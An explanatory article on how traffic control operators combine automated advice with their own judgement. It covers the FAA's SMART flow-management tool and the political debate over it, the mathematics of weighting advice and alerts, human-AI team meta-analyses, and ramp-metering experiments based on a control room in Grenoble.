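# How Traffic Control Operators Weigh Automated Advice Against Their Own Judgement, and What People Do When Signals Fail

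## What does an advisory system do in traffic control, and what is left to the operator?

Traffic control keeps road vehicles, aircraft and trains moving without collisions. People in control rooms do much of this work, and many now use software that monitors traffic and often suggests what to do next. An *advisory system* is software that informs, warns or recommends but leaves any action to a person. The *operator* is the person who decides what to do. A road operator might see a suggestion to hold more cars back at a motorway entrance, and an air traffic controller might see a suggested turn that keeps two aircraft apart. The suggestion may be wrong, and the operator may misjudge whether it is. A system's *reliability* is the share of cases in which its advice is right, and much of the subject concerns how people behave when reliability is high but not perfect.

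### Four control-room jobs

In a road traffic management centre, operators manage traffic on a motorway network or a city's main streets. They watch camera pictures and vehicle counts from detectors in the road, and take calls from police and patrols. They can respond by posting messages on overhead signs, lowering speed limits, closing lanes, or changing the timing plan for a group of traffic lights. Some motorways also have ramp lights, which let cars onto the main road one or two at a time to keep traffic there flowing. An operator who chooses a diversion is usually accepting one queue to reduce another, and may not learn for some time whether the choice was good.

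Air traffic controllers have less time. Each is responsible for the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, or for the runways and taxiways of an airport, and gives pilots instructions by radio. Their main duty is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, which is called separation. At cruising height, the usual minimum is five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. With a dozen aircraft on the display, a controller may have a few minutes to notice that two of them will come too close, choose a turn or a change of height, and radio the instruction.

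Traffic flow managers deal with the same aircraft earlier, and do not normally talk to the pilots. They compare the number of flights due in a sector or at an airport with the number it can handle. When there are too many, they hold flights on the ground, space them out or reroute them. Bad weather is a common reason for these measures, and managers plan them hours ahead. In the public argument over the American system described below, people have often treated flow managers and controllers as one group.

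A railway signaller (in North America, a dispatcher) decides which train goes where and in what order, by moving the points and clearing the signals along a stretch of track. Equipment called an interlocking prevents any combination of points and signals that would put two trains on conflicting paths, so the signaller's everyday decisions are mostly about order and delay. On many lines, software sets the routine routes. When the equipment fails and drivers have to move on spoken or written authority, the signaller again becomes responsible for preventing collisions.

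### The four stages, and the line between advising and acting

All four jobs break down into the same steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out these steps in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and argued that a designer can automate each one separately and to a different degree.

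In the motorway entrance example, detectors count the cars, which is gathering. Software predicts from the counts that the main road will jam within ten minutes, which is analysis. It then picks a slower release rate for the ramp lights, and finally sends them that rate. An engineer could end the automation after any of these steps and leave the rest to a person.

The three researchers used a ten-level scale for the choosing step. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the person learns of it afterwards or, at the top of the scale, may never learn of it.

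An alert belongs to the analysis step. A *conflict alert* is a warning on a controller's display that two aircraft are on course to come too close, but it doesn't propose a solution. *Resolution advice* goes one step further and recommends a specific manoeuvre to keep them apart, which puts it at about level 4. A system that acts unless someone stops it is at level 6.

The line between advising and acting falls between levels 5 and 6, and it depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. Up to level 5, the advice lapses, and any benefit it would have had is lost. At level 6, the advice takes effect whether it is good or bad, so an operator who was busy with something else has in practice agreed to it.

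The scale does not capture how free the person is in practice. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board aircraft, issues commands to climb or descend. In most cockpits the pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS meets the test for an advisory system. But they are trained to follow the command at once, and few people would call that advice. Working arrangements can make it easy or difficult to refuse a system that is advisory on paper.

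### SMART: an advisory system on a national scale

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, is trying out such a system, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The Air Current reported that Palantir, Thales and a smaller firm, Air Space Intelligence, competed for the work. The FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) on 22 June 2026 that Air Space Intelligence had won. The 12-year contract, worth nearly $876 million, also covers Flow Management Data and Services, a larger platform that includes SMART and will replace the flow managers' ageing software.

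SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on shift. It forecasts where demand will exceed capacity and suggests other departure times or routes. Of the four stages, it handles gathering, analysis and part of the choosing. Its purpose is to reduce delays, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* noted that it is not meant to improve safety. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, for Reuters, reported that its first planned use was to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather.

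Limited operations of the FAA's SMART tool began on 21 September 2026, with flights at the three large airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center forwards them to the facilities that handle the relevant airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA's phrase for this choice, "accept or pass".

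SMART is an advisory system by the test above, at around level 3 or 4. The scale assumes one person using one machine, but SMART's recommendations pass through a chain of people. Two other offices have already let a recommendation through by the time it reaches a local manager, so a manager who rejects it is also disagreeing with them. The chain might filter out bad advice, or it might lead each office to assume that another has checked it. The results the FAA has announced do not show which happens.

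FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said on 20 October that the agency would make recommendations to airlines about their schedules, but denied wanting to "nationalise" those schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). An airline may find it harder to dismiss advice from the agency that manages its airspace than advice from a software supplier.

#### The assurances

Officials and the software's maker have mostly responded to the fear that a machine will control air traffic. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace, and later called the tool "dumb AI". Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision." He compared the software to help in a chess game that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead.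 Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other airlines already use a similar product from his company.

These statements are consistent with the published chain of review. They concern the last of the four stages, where people clearly act and the software does not. A promise that a human decides does not show how much people rely on the software when they choose.

It has also been unclear who will use the tool. Buckendorf said it was for traffic managers, but Duffy had earlier described a controller getting a notice to alter a flight path slightly, an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict. He was speaking at a media event reported in AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists better awareness for controllers among the benefits. Bedford has since told Congress that SMART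 runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, the facilities that handle traffic between airports. Duffy may have been using "controller" loosely, or the plan may have changed. Either way, controllers who followed the announcements could reasonably have wondered whether the tool would soon appear on their displays.

#### The objections

Rep. Don Beyer demanded on launch day that the FAA stop using the system until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests had shown it to be safe (*Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). Beyer, a Democrat, represents the Virginia district that includes Reagan National, where a midair collision had killed 67 people the year before. He objected that the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". He also wrote that he had learned that day that nobody had consulted controllers about the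 design or trained them before the launch.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, confirmed part of this. In a statement carried by WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, it said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on its members' work. The union's complaint is narrower than Beyer's because it did not call the tool dangerous. Although the FAA could reply that controllers do not use SMART, they still handle the flights it helps to reroute, and they have to manage the result if a plan misjudges the load in their sector.

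Beyer then talked to Bedford. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that Beyer called it "a good conversation" and that it had eased some of his worries. But a week later he helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking for a pause.

In that letter, which Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) also signed and published, the lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations against other factors, whether staff can override one after local leadership has accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. A researcher would ask the same questions. The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, a federal category that covers traffic control systems and requires testing and operator training. They cited a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich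 Manzey for the claim that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked. People do, but operators also turn down good advice, which the lawmakers did not mention.

A few days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reported that they feared SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This worry seems exaggerated, because SMART is a planning tool whose output goes through several people and never directly to a pilot. The lawmakers also asked for measurable standards of reliability, a request that was harder to dismiss.

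#### Expansion in November, and where things stand

On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. The agency reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington since the launch, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Ryan (2026) observed in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

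The 180 flights rerouted over 50 days amount to only three or four a day across three large airports, and the total saving was about 30 hours of flying. The count also leaves out the recommendations that staff refused and doesn't show when a reroute made things worse elsewhere. The results could reflect a good tool that people used cautiously, or a mediocre one from which staff accepted only the best recommendations.

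Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask what data had justified the expansion. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who voiced safety concerns. The agency declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

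Bedford testified on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said the FAA had expanded the tool because people in the industry wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. He also said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find a way round a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. That may be true, but a trial needs cases where the tool did help. When Rep. Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show readiness to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer working within the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems, but named no specific benchmark. Rep. Rick Larsen said aviation labour groups were telling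 Congress that controllers' procedures had changed, despite the FAA's assurance that they had not.

Whatever SMART's merits, the FAA gave up the chance to finish a contained trial by expanding it nationwide with 40 days left in the planned 90-day evaluation.

### Words for what operators do with advice

Researchers use several terms for operators' responses, and ordinary speech blurs them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
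|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Following a recommendation the system has made | A road operator sends the proposed ramp-light setting to the lights. |
| Compliance | Acting because the system has raised an alert | A conflict alert appears, and the controller turns one of the two aircraft. |
| Reliance | Taking no action because the system has raised no alert | No conflict alert appears, so the controller leaves two converging aircraft on their headings. |
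| Automation bias | Accepting advice that other available information shows to be wrong | A road operator approves a diversion although a camera shows a lorry blocking it. |
| Disuse | Ignoring or rejecting advice that would have helped | A signaller dismisses a change in train order that would have saved ten minutes of delay. |

Acceptance, compliance and reliance are neutral descriptions of what an operator does, while automation bias and disuse are criticisms that require knowing whether the advice was right. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 95 are good. An operator who accepts all 100 has accepted five bad ones, but this is automation bias only if the operator could have caught them by other means, such as a camera or a phone call. An operator who accepts only 80 has rejected 20, at least 15 of them good. The second operator looks more independent but has done worse if missing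 a benefit is about as harmful as making a bad decision, which is often not the case.

An acceptance rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether SMART's users trust it too much or too little. To find out, the FAA would need a record of each recommendation, how staff responded, what else they could see, and how things turned out. The October letter included questions about the first two.

### Why signal failure belongs to the same subject

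Drivers and pedestrians also depend on automated guidance. At modern traffic lights, detectors register waiting vehicles, and a controller box works out the demand and selects who goes next. These are the first three of the four stages, and the driver does the fourth by stopping or going. A red light is a legal order, not advice, so drivers should not weigh it against their own judgement, but it cannot physically stop them. A driver who goes through on green with barely a glance to the side is relying on the cross traffic to have a red light and obey it, much as an air traffic controller may rely on an alert to appear if two aircraft get too close.

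When the power fails, the driver takes over the first three stages all at once. At a *dark signal*, a traffic light that shows nothing, the driver has to look for other traffic and judge whether the time between two vehicles is long enough to cross or pull out. Traffic engineers call that judgement *gap acceptance*. Pedestrians have to do the same when a crossing light is out, at greater risk of injury.

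Operators can have difficulty noticing when an advisory system fails, because wrong advice on a control-room screen usually looks just like right advice. Drivers can easily see when a signal is dark, so their difficulty is coping with the failure.

When air traffic control equipment fails, the FAA can also keep aircraft on the ground. On the day SMART launched, a circuit blew at the FAA's Philadelphia facility, and the backup line was useless because a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, as TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported. In November it stopped departures across the country. "When the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do," the president of the controllers' union told Hurt (2026), in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*. Controllers are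 the fallback, but grounding aircraft reduces the traffic to a level they can manage. At a road junction where the signals are dark, cars keep coming, and drivers have to sort out who goes first until a police officer turns up.

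## How should an operator combine the advice with their own judgement?

A single outcome cannot show whether an operator used advice well. A controller may have good reason to follow a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, or may reject a sound one on a hunch without causing any harm. A fair standard must be based on what the operator could have known at the time: how often the tool is wrong, how often the operator is wrong, and whether they tend to be wrong in the same cases. The calculation differs for estimates, choices and alerts. All the control-room examples in this section are invented, and their numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

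### Estimates: how far to move

Psychologists who study advice often ask someone for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and let them revise their own. They then calculate the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose a lorry has broken down on a motorway and a road operator expects the incident to last 40 minutes. The tool's forecast is 60 minutes, and the operator settles on 45. The operator has moved 5 minutes of the 20-minute gap between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.25.

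Whether 0.25 is too low depends on the track records of the operator and the tool. Suppose the operator's forecasts are typically off by 20 minutes and the tool's by 10, neither runs consistently long or short, and their errors are independent. The best weights are then proportional to precision, which is 1 divided by the typical error squared. The tool's precision is 1/100 and the operator's is 1/400, so the tool should get four times the operator's weight, or 0.8 of the total. The best estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 56 minutes.

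Forecasts that combine the two in this way are typically off by about 9 minutes, which is slightly better than the tool alone. At a weight of 0.25, the typical error is about 15 minutes, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the tool alone.

That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the operator and the tool both use the same faulty detector, they will go wrong in the same direction. With *a* for the operator's typical error, *b* for the tool's and *r* for the correlation between them, the best weight on the tool is

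(a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

With no correlation this gives 0.8, as before. If the correlation is 0.5, it gives 1, so the operator's forecast adds nothing to the tool's.

The operator may also have information about the incident that the tool lacks. Suppose a patrol has phoned to say that a recovery truck is already towing the lorry away. Suppose too that forecasts made after such a call are typically only 5 minutes out. The best weight on the tool then drops to 0.2 and the best estimate to 44 minutes. The operator's answer of 45 minutes, which looked stubborn earlier, is now almost right. Anyone who studies the decision later without knowing about the call will wrongly think the operator was stubborn.

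In experiments, people usually adjust their estimates towards advice less than they should. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway is about right when the adviser is as accurate as oneself, so people gave even the advisers who sounded good slightly less weight than an equally accurate adviser deserves. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. The tasks included guessing rents and coffee sales, mostly with an anonymous adviser, so the exact percentages may not apply in a control room.

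Very different habits can also produce the same average. A mean weight of about a third could come from everyone moving a third of the way towards the advice, or from one person in three adopting it outright while the others ignore it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is a newer meta-analysis of such differences. A control room could find out which pattern its own staff followed only if they recorded an estimate before they saw the tool's.

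### Choices: when to give way

An operator who has to send traffic down one of two roads must decide whether to follow the tool, because there is no compromise between the two. The benefit comes from following it in the right cases.

In another invented example, an operator and a tool each try to pick the better of two diversions. Easy and hard cases are equally common. The tool is right 81% of the time in both, while the operator is right in 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones.

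| Who decides | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator always | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| Tool always | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Tool on hard cases only | 98% | 81% | 89.5% |
| Tool on a random half of cases | 89.5% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Tool on hard cases only, but it finds the same cases hard | 98% | 65% | 81.5% |

The tool is less accurate than the operator overall, but it can raise their combined score by more than five points if the operator follows its advice only on the hard cases.

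The last two rows show how the gain can disappear. An operator who cannot tell which cases are hard, and defers at random, does worse than one who never looks at the tool. If the operator is equally good at recognising easy and hard cases, classifying about 61% of them correctly is enough to break even.

In the last row the tool is still right 81% of the time overall, but it is right on 97% of easy cases and 65% of the ones the operator finds hard. Deferring on the hard cases makes things worse. An operator who knew only the overall figure could not tell whether to defer, because it is the same in both versions.

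*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two parties who each give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time. It proves that for any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, there are situations in which the rule does worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always sides with the same one. The paper points to a safer arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. For example, a road operator might follow the tool's diversions except when one crosses a closed bridge.

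The pair's performance therefore depends on how it settles disagreements. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out that the pair beats each of its members if two conditions hold, and not otherwise, assuming that nobody overrules an answer on which both agree. The person must be right in more than half of the disagreements settled in the person's favour, and the machine must be right in more than half of those settled in its favour.

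They then examined seven sets of medical data in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The combination of clinician and AI did better than either alone in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and his co-authors call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

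Their own counts, however, suggest that clinicians usually rejected the AI's wrong advice and lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers, which is disuse. Across those four data sets, clinicians switched in only about a third of the 2,016 cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. They switched in about one in seven of the 1,188 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Committing to an answer first may have made them less willing to switch. All four data sets also came from studies with a simulated AI.

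### Alerts: why most of them can be false

An alert turns an uncertain measurement into a yes or no. Software can predict how close two aircraft will pass, but some harmless encounters will look more dangerous than some real conflicts. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates two properties that people often confuse. *Sensitivity* is how well the system can tell a real conflict from a harmless encounter. The *threshold* is how much evidence it takes to set off an alert. Better radar or software can raise sensitivity. Lowering the threshold leaves sensitivity unchanged, so the system catches more conflicts but also gives more false alarms.

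The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect.

A hypothetical conflict alert detects 99% of real conflicts and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless encounters. Its d′ is about 4.65, which is excellent. If one encounter in every 1,000 is a real conflict, a million encounters include 1,000 conflicts, of which the system detects 990. The other 999,000 encounters are harmless, but 1% of them trigger false alarms, for a total of 9,990. Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

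The system is still right in 99% of all encounters, but most of its alerts are false. Harmless encounters are so common that a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than there are real conflicts. A controller who hears the 99% figure might wrongly expect 99% of alerts to be real. When the system gives no alert, it is wrong only about once in 99,000 times. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) raised the same problem for collision warnings in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*.

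A 9% chance of a real conflict is a reason to look, and the controller can use odds to combine the alert with what they see. Before the alert, the odds of a conflict were 1 to 999. An alert is 99 times as likely in a real conflict as in a harmless encounter, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 10. If the controller then sees that both aircraft are cleared to the same height, and if this is 20 times as common in real conflicts, the odds rise to about 2 to 1 in favour of a conflict. If the controller instead sees that one pilot has already agreed to level off at a safe height, and if this is 20 times as common in harmless encounters, the odds fall to about 1 to 200.

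Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the controller's check uses information that the alert did not. A controller who rechecks the predicted paths that triggered the alert is counting the same evidence twice.

The decision to act also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a conflict is 100 times as bad as turning an aircraft needlessly, a turn is worthwhile whenever the chance of a conflict is above about 1%. In the invented example, a controller with no time to check should act on the alert, even though it is probably false. If the odds of a conflict are only 1 to 200, the controller can leave both aircraft alone.

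The same reasoning can justify a threshold that seems absurdly low. To catch 99.9% of conflicts with the same sensitivity, the invented system would have to give false alarms in about 6% of harmless encounters. Per million encounters, it would catch 9 of the 10 conflicts it had been missing and add about 49,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. The change is worthwhile only if missing a conflict is more than roughly 5,500 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true if the missed conflict could end in a collision and the false alarm takes up a few seconds of the operator's attention.

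But this calculation assumes that the fiftieth false alarm of the week does no more harm than the first. If controllers begin to dismiss alerts, the lower threshold could lead to more missed conflicts. Field data are needed to show whether they dismiss alerts.

### What two people can do together

An operator and a tool that disagree are much like two colleagues who disagree, except that colleagues can tell each other how sure they are. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested how much sharing confidence helps. Pairs of volunteers saw two displays of striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. One patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest, and each person chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

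In the first experiment, with 15 pairs whose members were similarly good at the task, the joint answers showed greater sensitivity than those of the better member. The results fitted a model in which people share only their confidence:

joint sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two members' individual sensitivities. The formula predicts that if the members are equally sensitive, the pair's sensitivity will be about 41% higher than either member's. If one member has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, it predicts that the pair will do worse than the better member alone, because the weaker member's confidence has more influence than their precision merits. Ideal weighting would give the pair a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's.

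To test the prediction, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display in some trials. The gain from working together disappeared, and most of the very unequal pairs did worse than their better member did alone.

Two further experiments tested the effects of conversation and feedback separately. In the first, fourteen pairs saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after every trial, but could not discuss their choices, and they gained nothing. In the second, eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they did gain. An advisory system that shows only a recommendation gives its operator about as much information as the partners who could not talk had. However, the experiments were small and used a very simple visual task, and people in a control room may be less frank about how sure they are.

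Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, got a similar gain without any conversation. He had 38 people do the same kind of task alone and rate their confidence, and afterwards he matched them into pairs. For each question he took the answer of the more confident member, after adjusting for each person's general level of confidence. This rule scored 69.9%, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and it beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs.

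He then asked which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and included some questions that most people get wrong. On the questions that most people got right, the more confident answer was correct 85.9% of the time and the better member 82.5%. On the misleading questions, the more confident answer was correct only 19.9% of the time, below both the better member (26.6%) and the worse one (25.2%). People were more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. Koriat gives the example of the capital of Australia, where someone who is sure of the answer is more likely to be thinking of Sydney, which is wrong.

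The same problem could arise in a control room when the operator and the tool rely on the same misleading information. If a failed detector makes a blocked road look empty, the tool may report with high confidence that the road is clear, and the operator may feel just as sure. A camera picture or a call from a patrol would then be more useful than a second confident opinion based on the same detector.

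### What people do with a machine's advice

People use advice from machines less efficiently than advice from each other, at least in the laboratory. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether speckled images were mostly blue or mostly orange. On some trials the participants first saw the answer of an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. Copying the aid would have given them 93%, and ideally weighting both judgements about 96%.

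In one version, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, but people did no better than those who saw only the verdict. Adding points for correct answers did not close the gap either. Participants knew that a higher number was better, but nobody had explained what a reading such as 2.14 meant, which may be why they made so little use of it. An AI's confidence can help if it is informative. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), each AI was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. When that separation was better, people were more likely to beat both their own score and the AI's.

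People learn to rely more on an automated aid as it improves, but not enough. In an experiment with 127 people, *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped most. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, also found that people working with an aid were far less efficient than pairs of people.

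The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by the same researchers. One, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports results as *g*, a difference in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). This loss appeared in tasks that required choosing from a fixed set of options, which is discouraging for traffic control, where many recommendations have that form.

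The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro's team discusses used the same procedure for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The team suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the invented diversion example, in which the operator gains by recognising the hard cases.

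Studies of newer AI show the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the division of labour may not be the cause. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It is also slightly biased against the combination, because it uses the higher of two noisy scores as the benchmark.

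Neither average is enough to decide what a traffic control room should do. The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, which include many of the tools that operators use. Experiments also score people on tasks that the researchers fixed in advance, while an operator may be there mainly to handle events that nobody planned for. But the averages undermine the assumption that a person who checks a good tool must improve its decisions.

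Many of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave any participants feedback on whether their answers were right. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though the difference between these results was uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

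None of those studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so the link may have another cause. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were told the right answer after every trial and still did worse than the aid. Feedback is probably more useful when it shows people which kinds of case the tool gets wrong, but traffic operators rarely learn even whether a single decision was right. An operator who chooses one diversion can see the queue it produces but not the queue the alternative would have caused.

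## What do road traffic operators do when the advice may be wrong?

Much of the laboratory evidence on advice comes from tasks such as comparing striped patches, which are very different from control-room work. Natan Morar and his doctoral supervisor at the University of Birmingham, Chris Baber, chose the road traffic control task of setting the ramp lights on a busy main road. They based three experiments on a control room in Grenoble, in south-east France, as part of the European research project SPEEDD. *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) describes all three in detail.

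### Ramp metering and the Grenoble control room

Ramp metering means controlling the rate at which ramp lights let cars through. A low rate limits traffic on the main road, but it creates a queue on the ramp that can spill onto local streets. Raising the rate clears the ramp but puts more traffic on the main road, so whoever sets it needs to know how full both the ramp and the main road are.

*User requirements and scenario definition* (Canudas de Wit, Bellicot and colleagues, 2014) describes 130 magnetic sensors under the surface of Grenoble's south ring, a road that links two long-distance motorways. The sensors send vehicle counts and speeds every 15 seconds. Their data were normally accurate to within 4%, but sensors sometimes failed for days or weeks, and a few temporarily gave very large errors. Software that works correctly can still give bad advice if the sensors it relies on have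 these faults.

When the project began, the ramp lights in Grenoble followed a timetable, and operators could only switch them on or off. Operators spotted most incidents by eye and typed them into a log. They also had software that raised an alert when a camera showed a pedestrian, a cyclist or a stopped vehicle, but it did not take account of planned roadworks, so maintenance crews set it off too. Operators therefore checked the camera the first time an alert came from a particular place. This saves effort when a crew is there all day, but a real breakdown at the same spot might then go unchecked.

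SPEEDD's engineers wanted to add software that would work out the ramp rates from the sensor data. The operators' new job would be to notice when the software was wrong.

### Checking the answer but not the ramp

Morar's first experiment tested whether people would notice two kinds of fault. The screen had four panels. One gave the computer's suggestion to raise, lower or keep the rate at which a ramp's lights released cars, with buttons to accept or challenge it. Another was a graph of that rate and the number of cars on the ramp. The other two were a map and a diagram of all the ramps.

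Participants checked the suggestion against the graph with a simple rule. If the ramp was full and the rate low, the rate should go up; if the ramp was nearly empty and the rate high, it should go down; otherwise it should stay the same. They also had to check that all four panels showed the same ramp, because a mismatch represented a data fault that could mean the suggestion was for a different ramp. They were supposed to accept the suggestion only if it fitted the graph and the panels matched, which was the case in 8 of the 32 trials. In 8 trials only the suggestion was wrong, in 8 only the panels were mismatched, and in 8 both faults were present.

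Three professionals from the Grenoble control room scored 97%, 100% and 97%. Seventeen engineering students also took part, but Morar left out one who had misunderstood the task. Three of the other 16 did as well as the professionals, and the remaining 13 scored between 69% and about 95%. These 13 usually caught a suggestion that did not fit the graph. Most of their mistakes came when the suggestion fitted the graph but the panels showed different ramps, and they got only about 1 in 8 of these trials right. Individual scores varied so much around this average that most of the 13 must have got none of these trials right, while two or three got several.

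Morar also tracked the eye movements of seven students, two from the stronger group and five from the weaker one. Both groups looked at nearly all the panels in most trials, so the weaker students did not simply overlook the map and the diagram. But they spent much more of their time on the graph than on the map or the diagram, while the stronger students divided their time fairly evenly among the three. The weaker students also looked at the suggestion longer each time, typically for 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the stronger students.

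The weaker students switched between panels about five times per trial, whatever the outcome. The stronger students switched about seven times when they correctly accepted a suggestion and only twice when they wrongly accepted one. Morar takes this as a sign that the stronger students adapted their search to the trial. But the three best students made only one mistake between them, so the figure of two switches can come from one trial at most.

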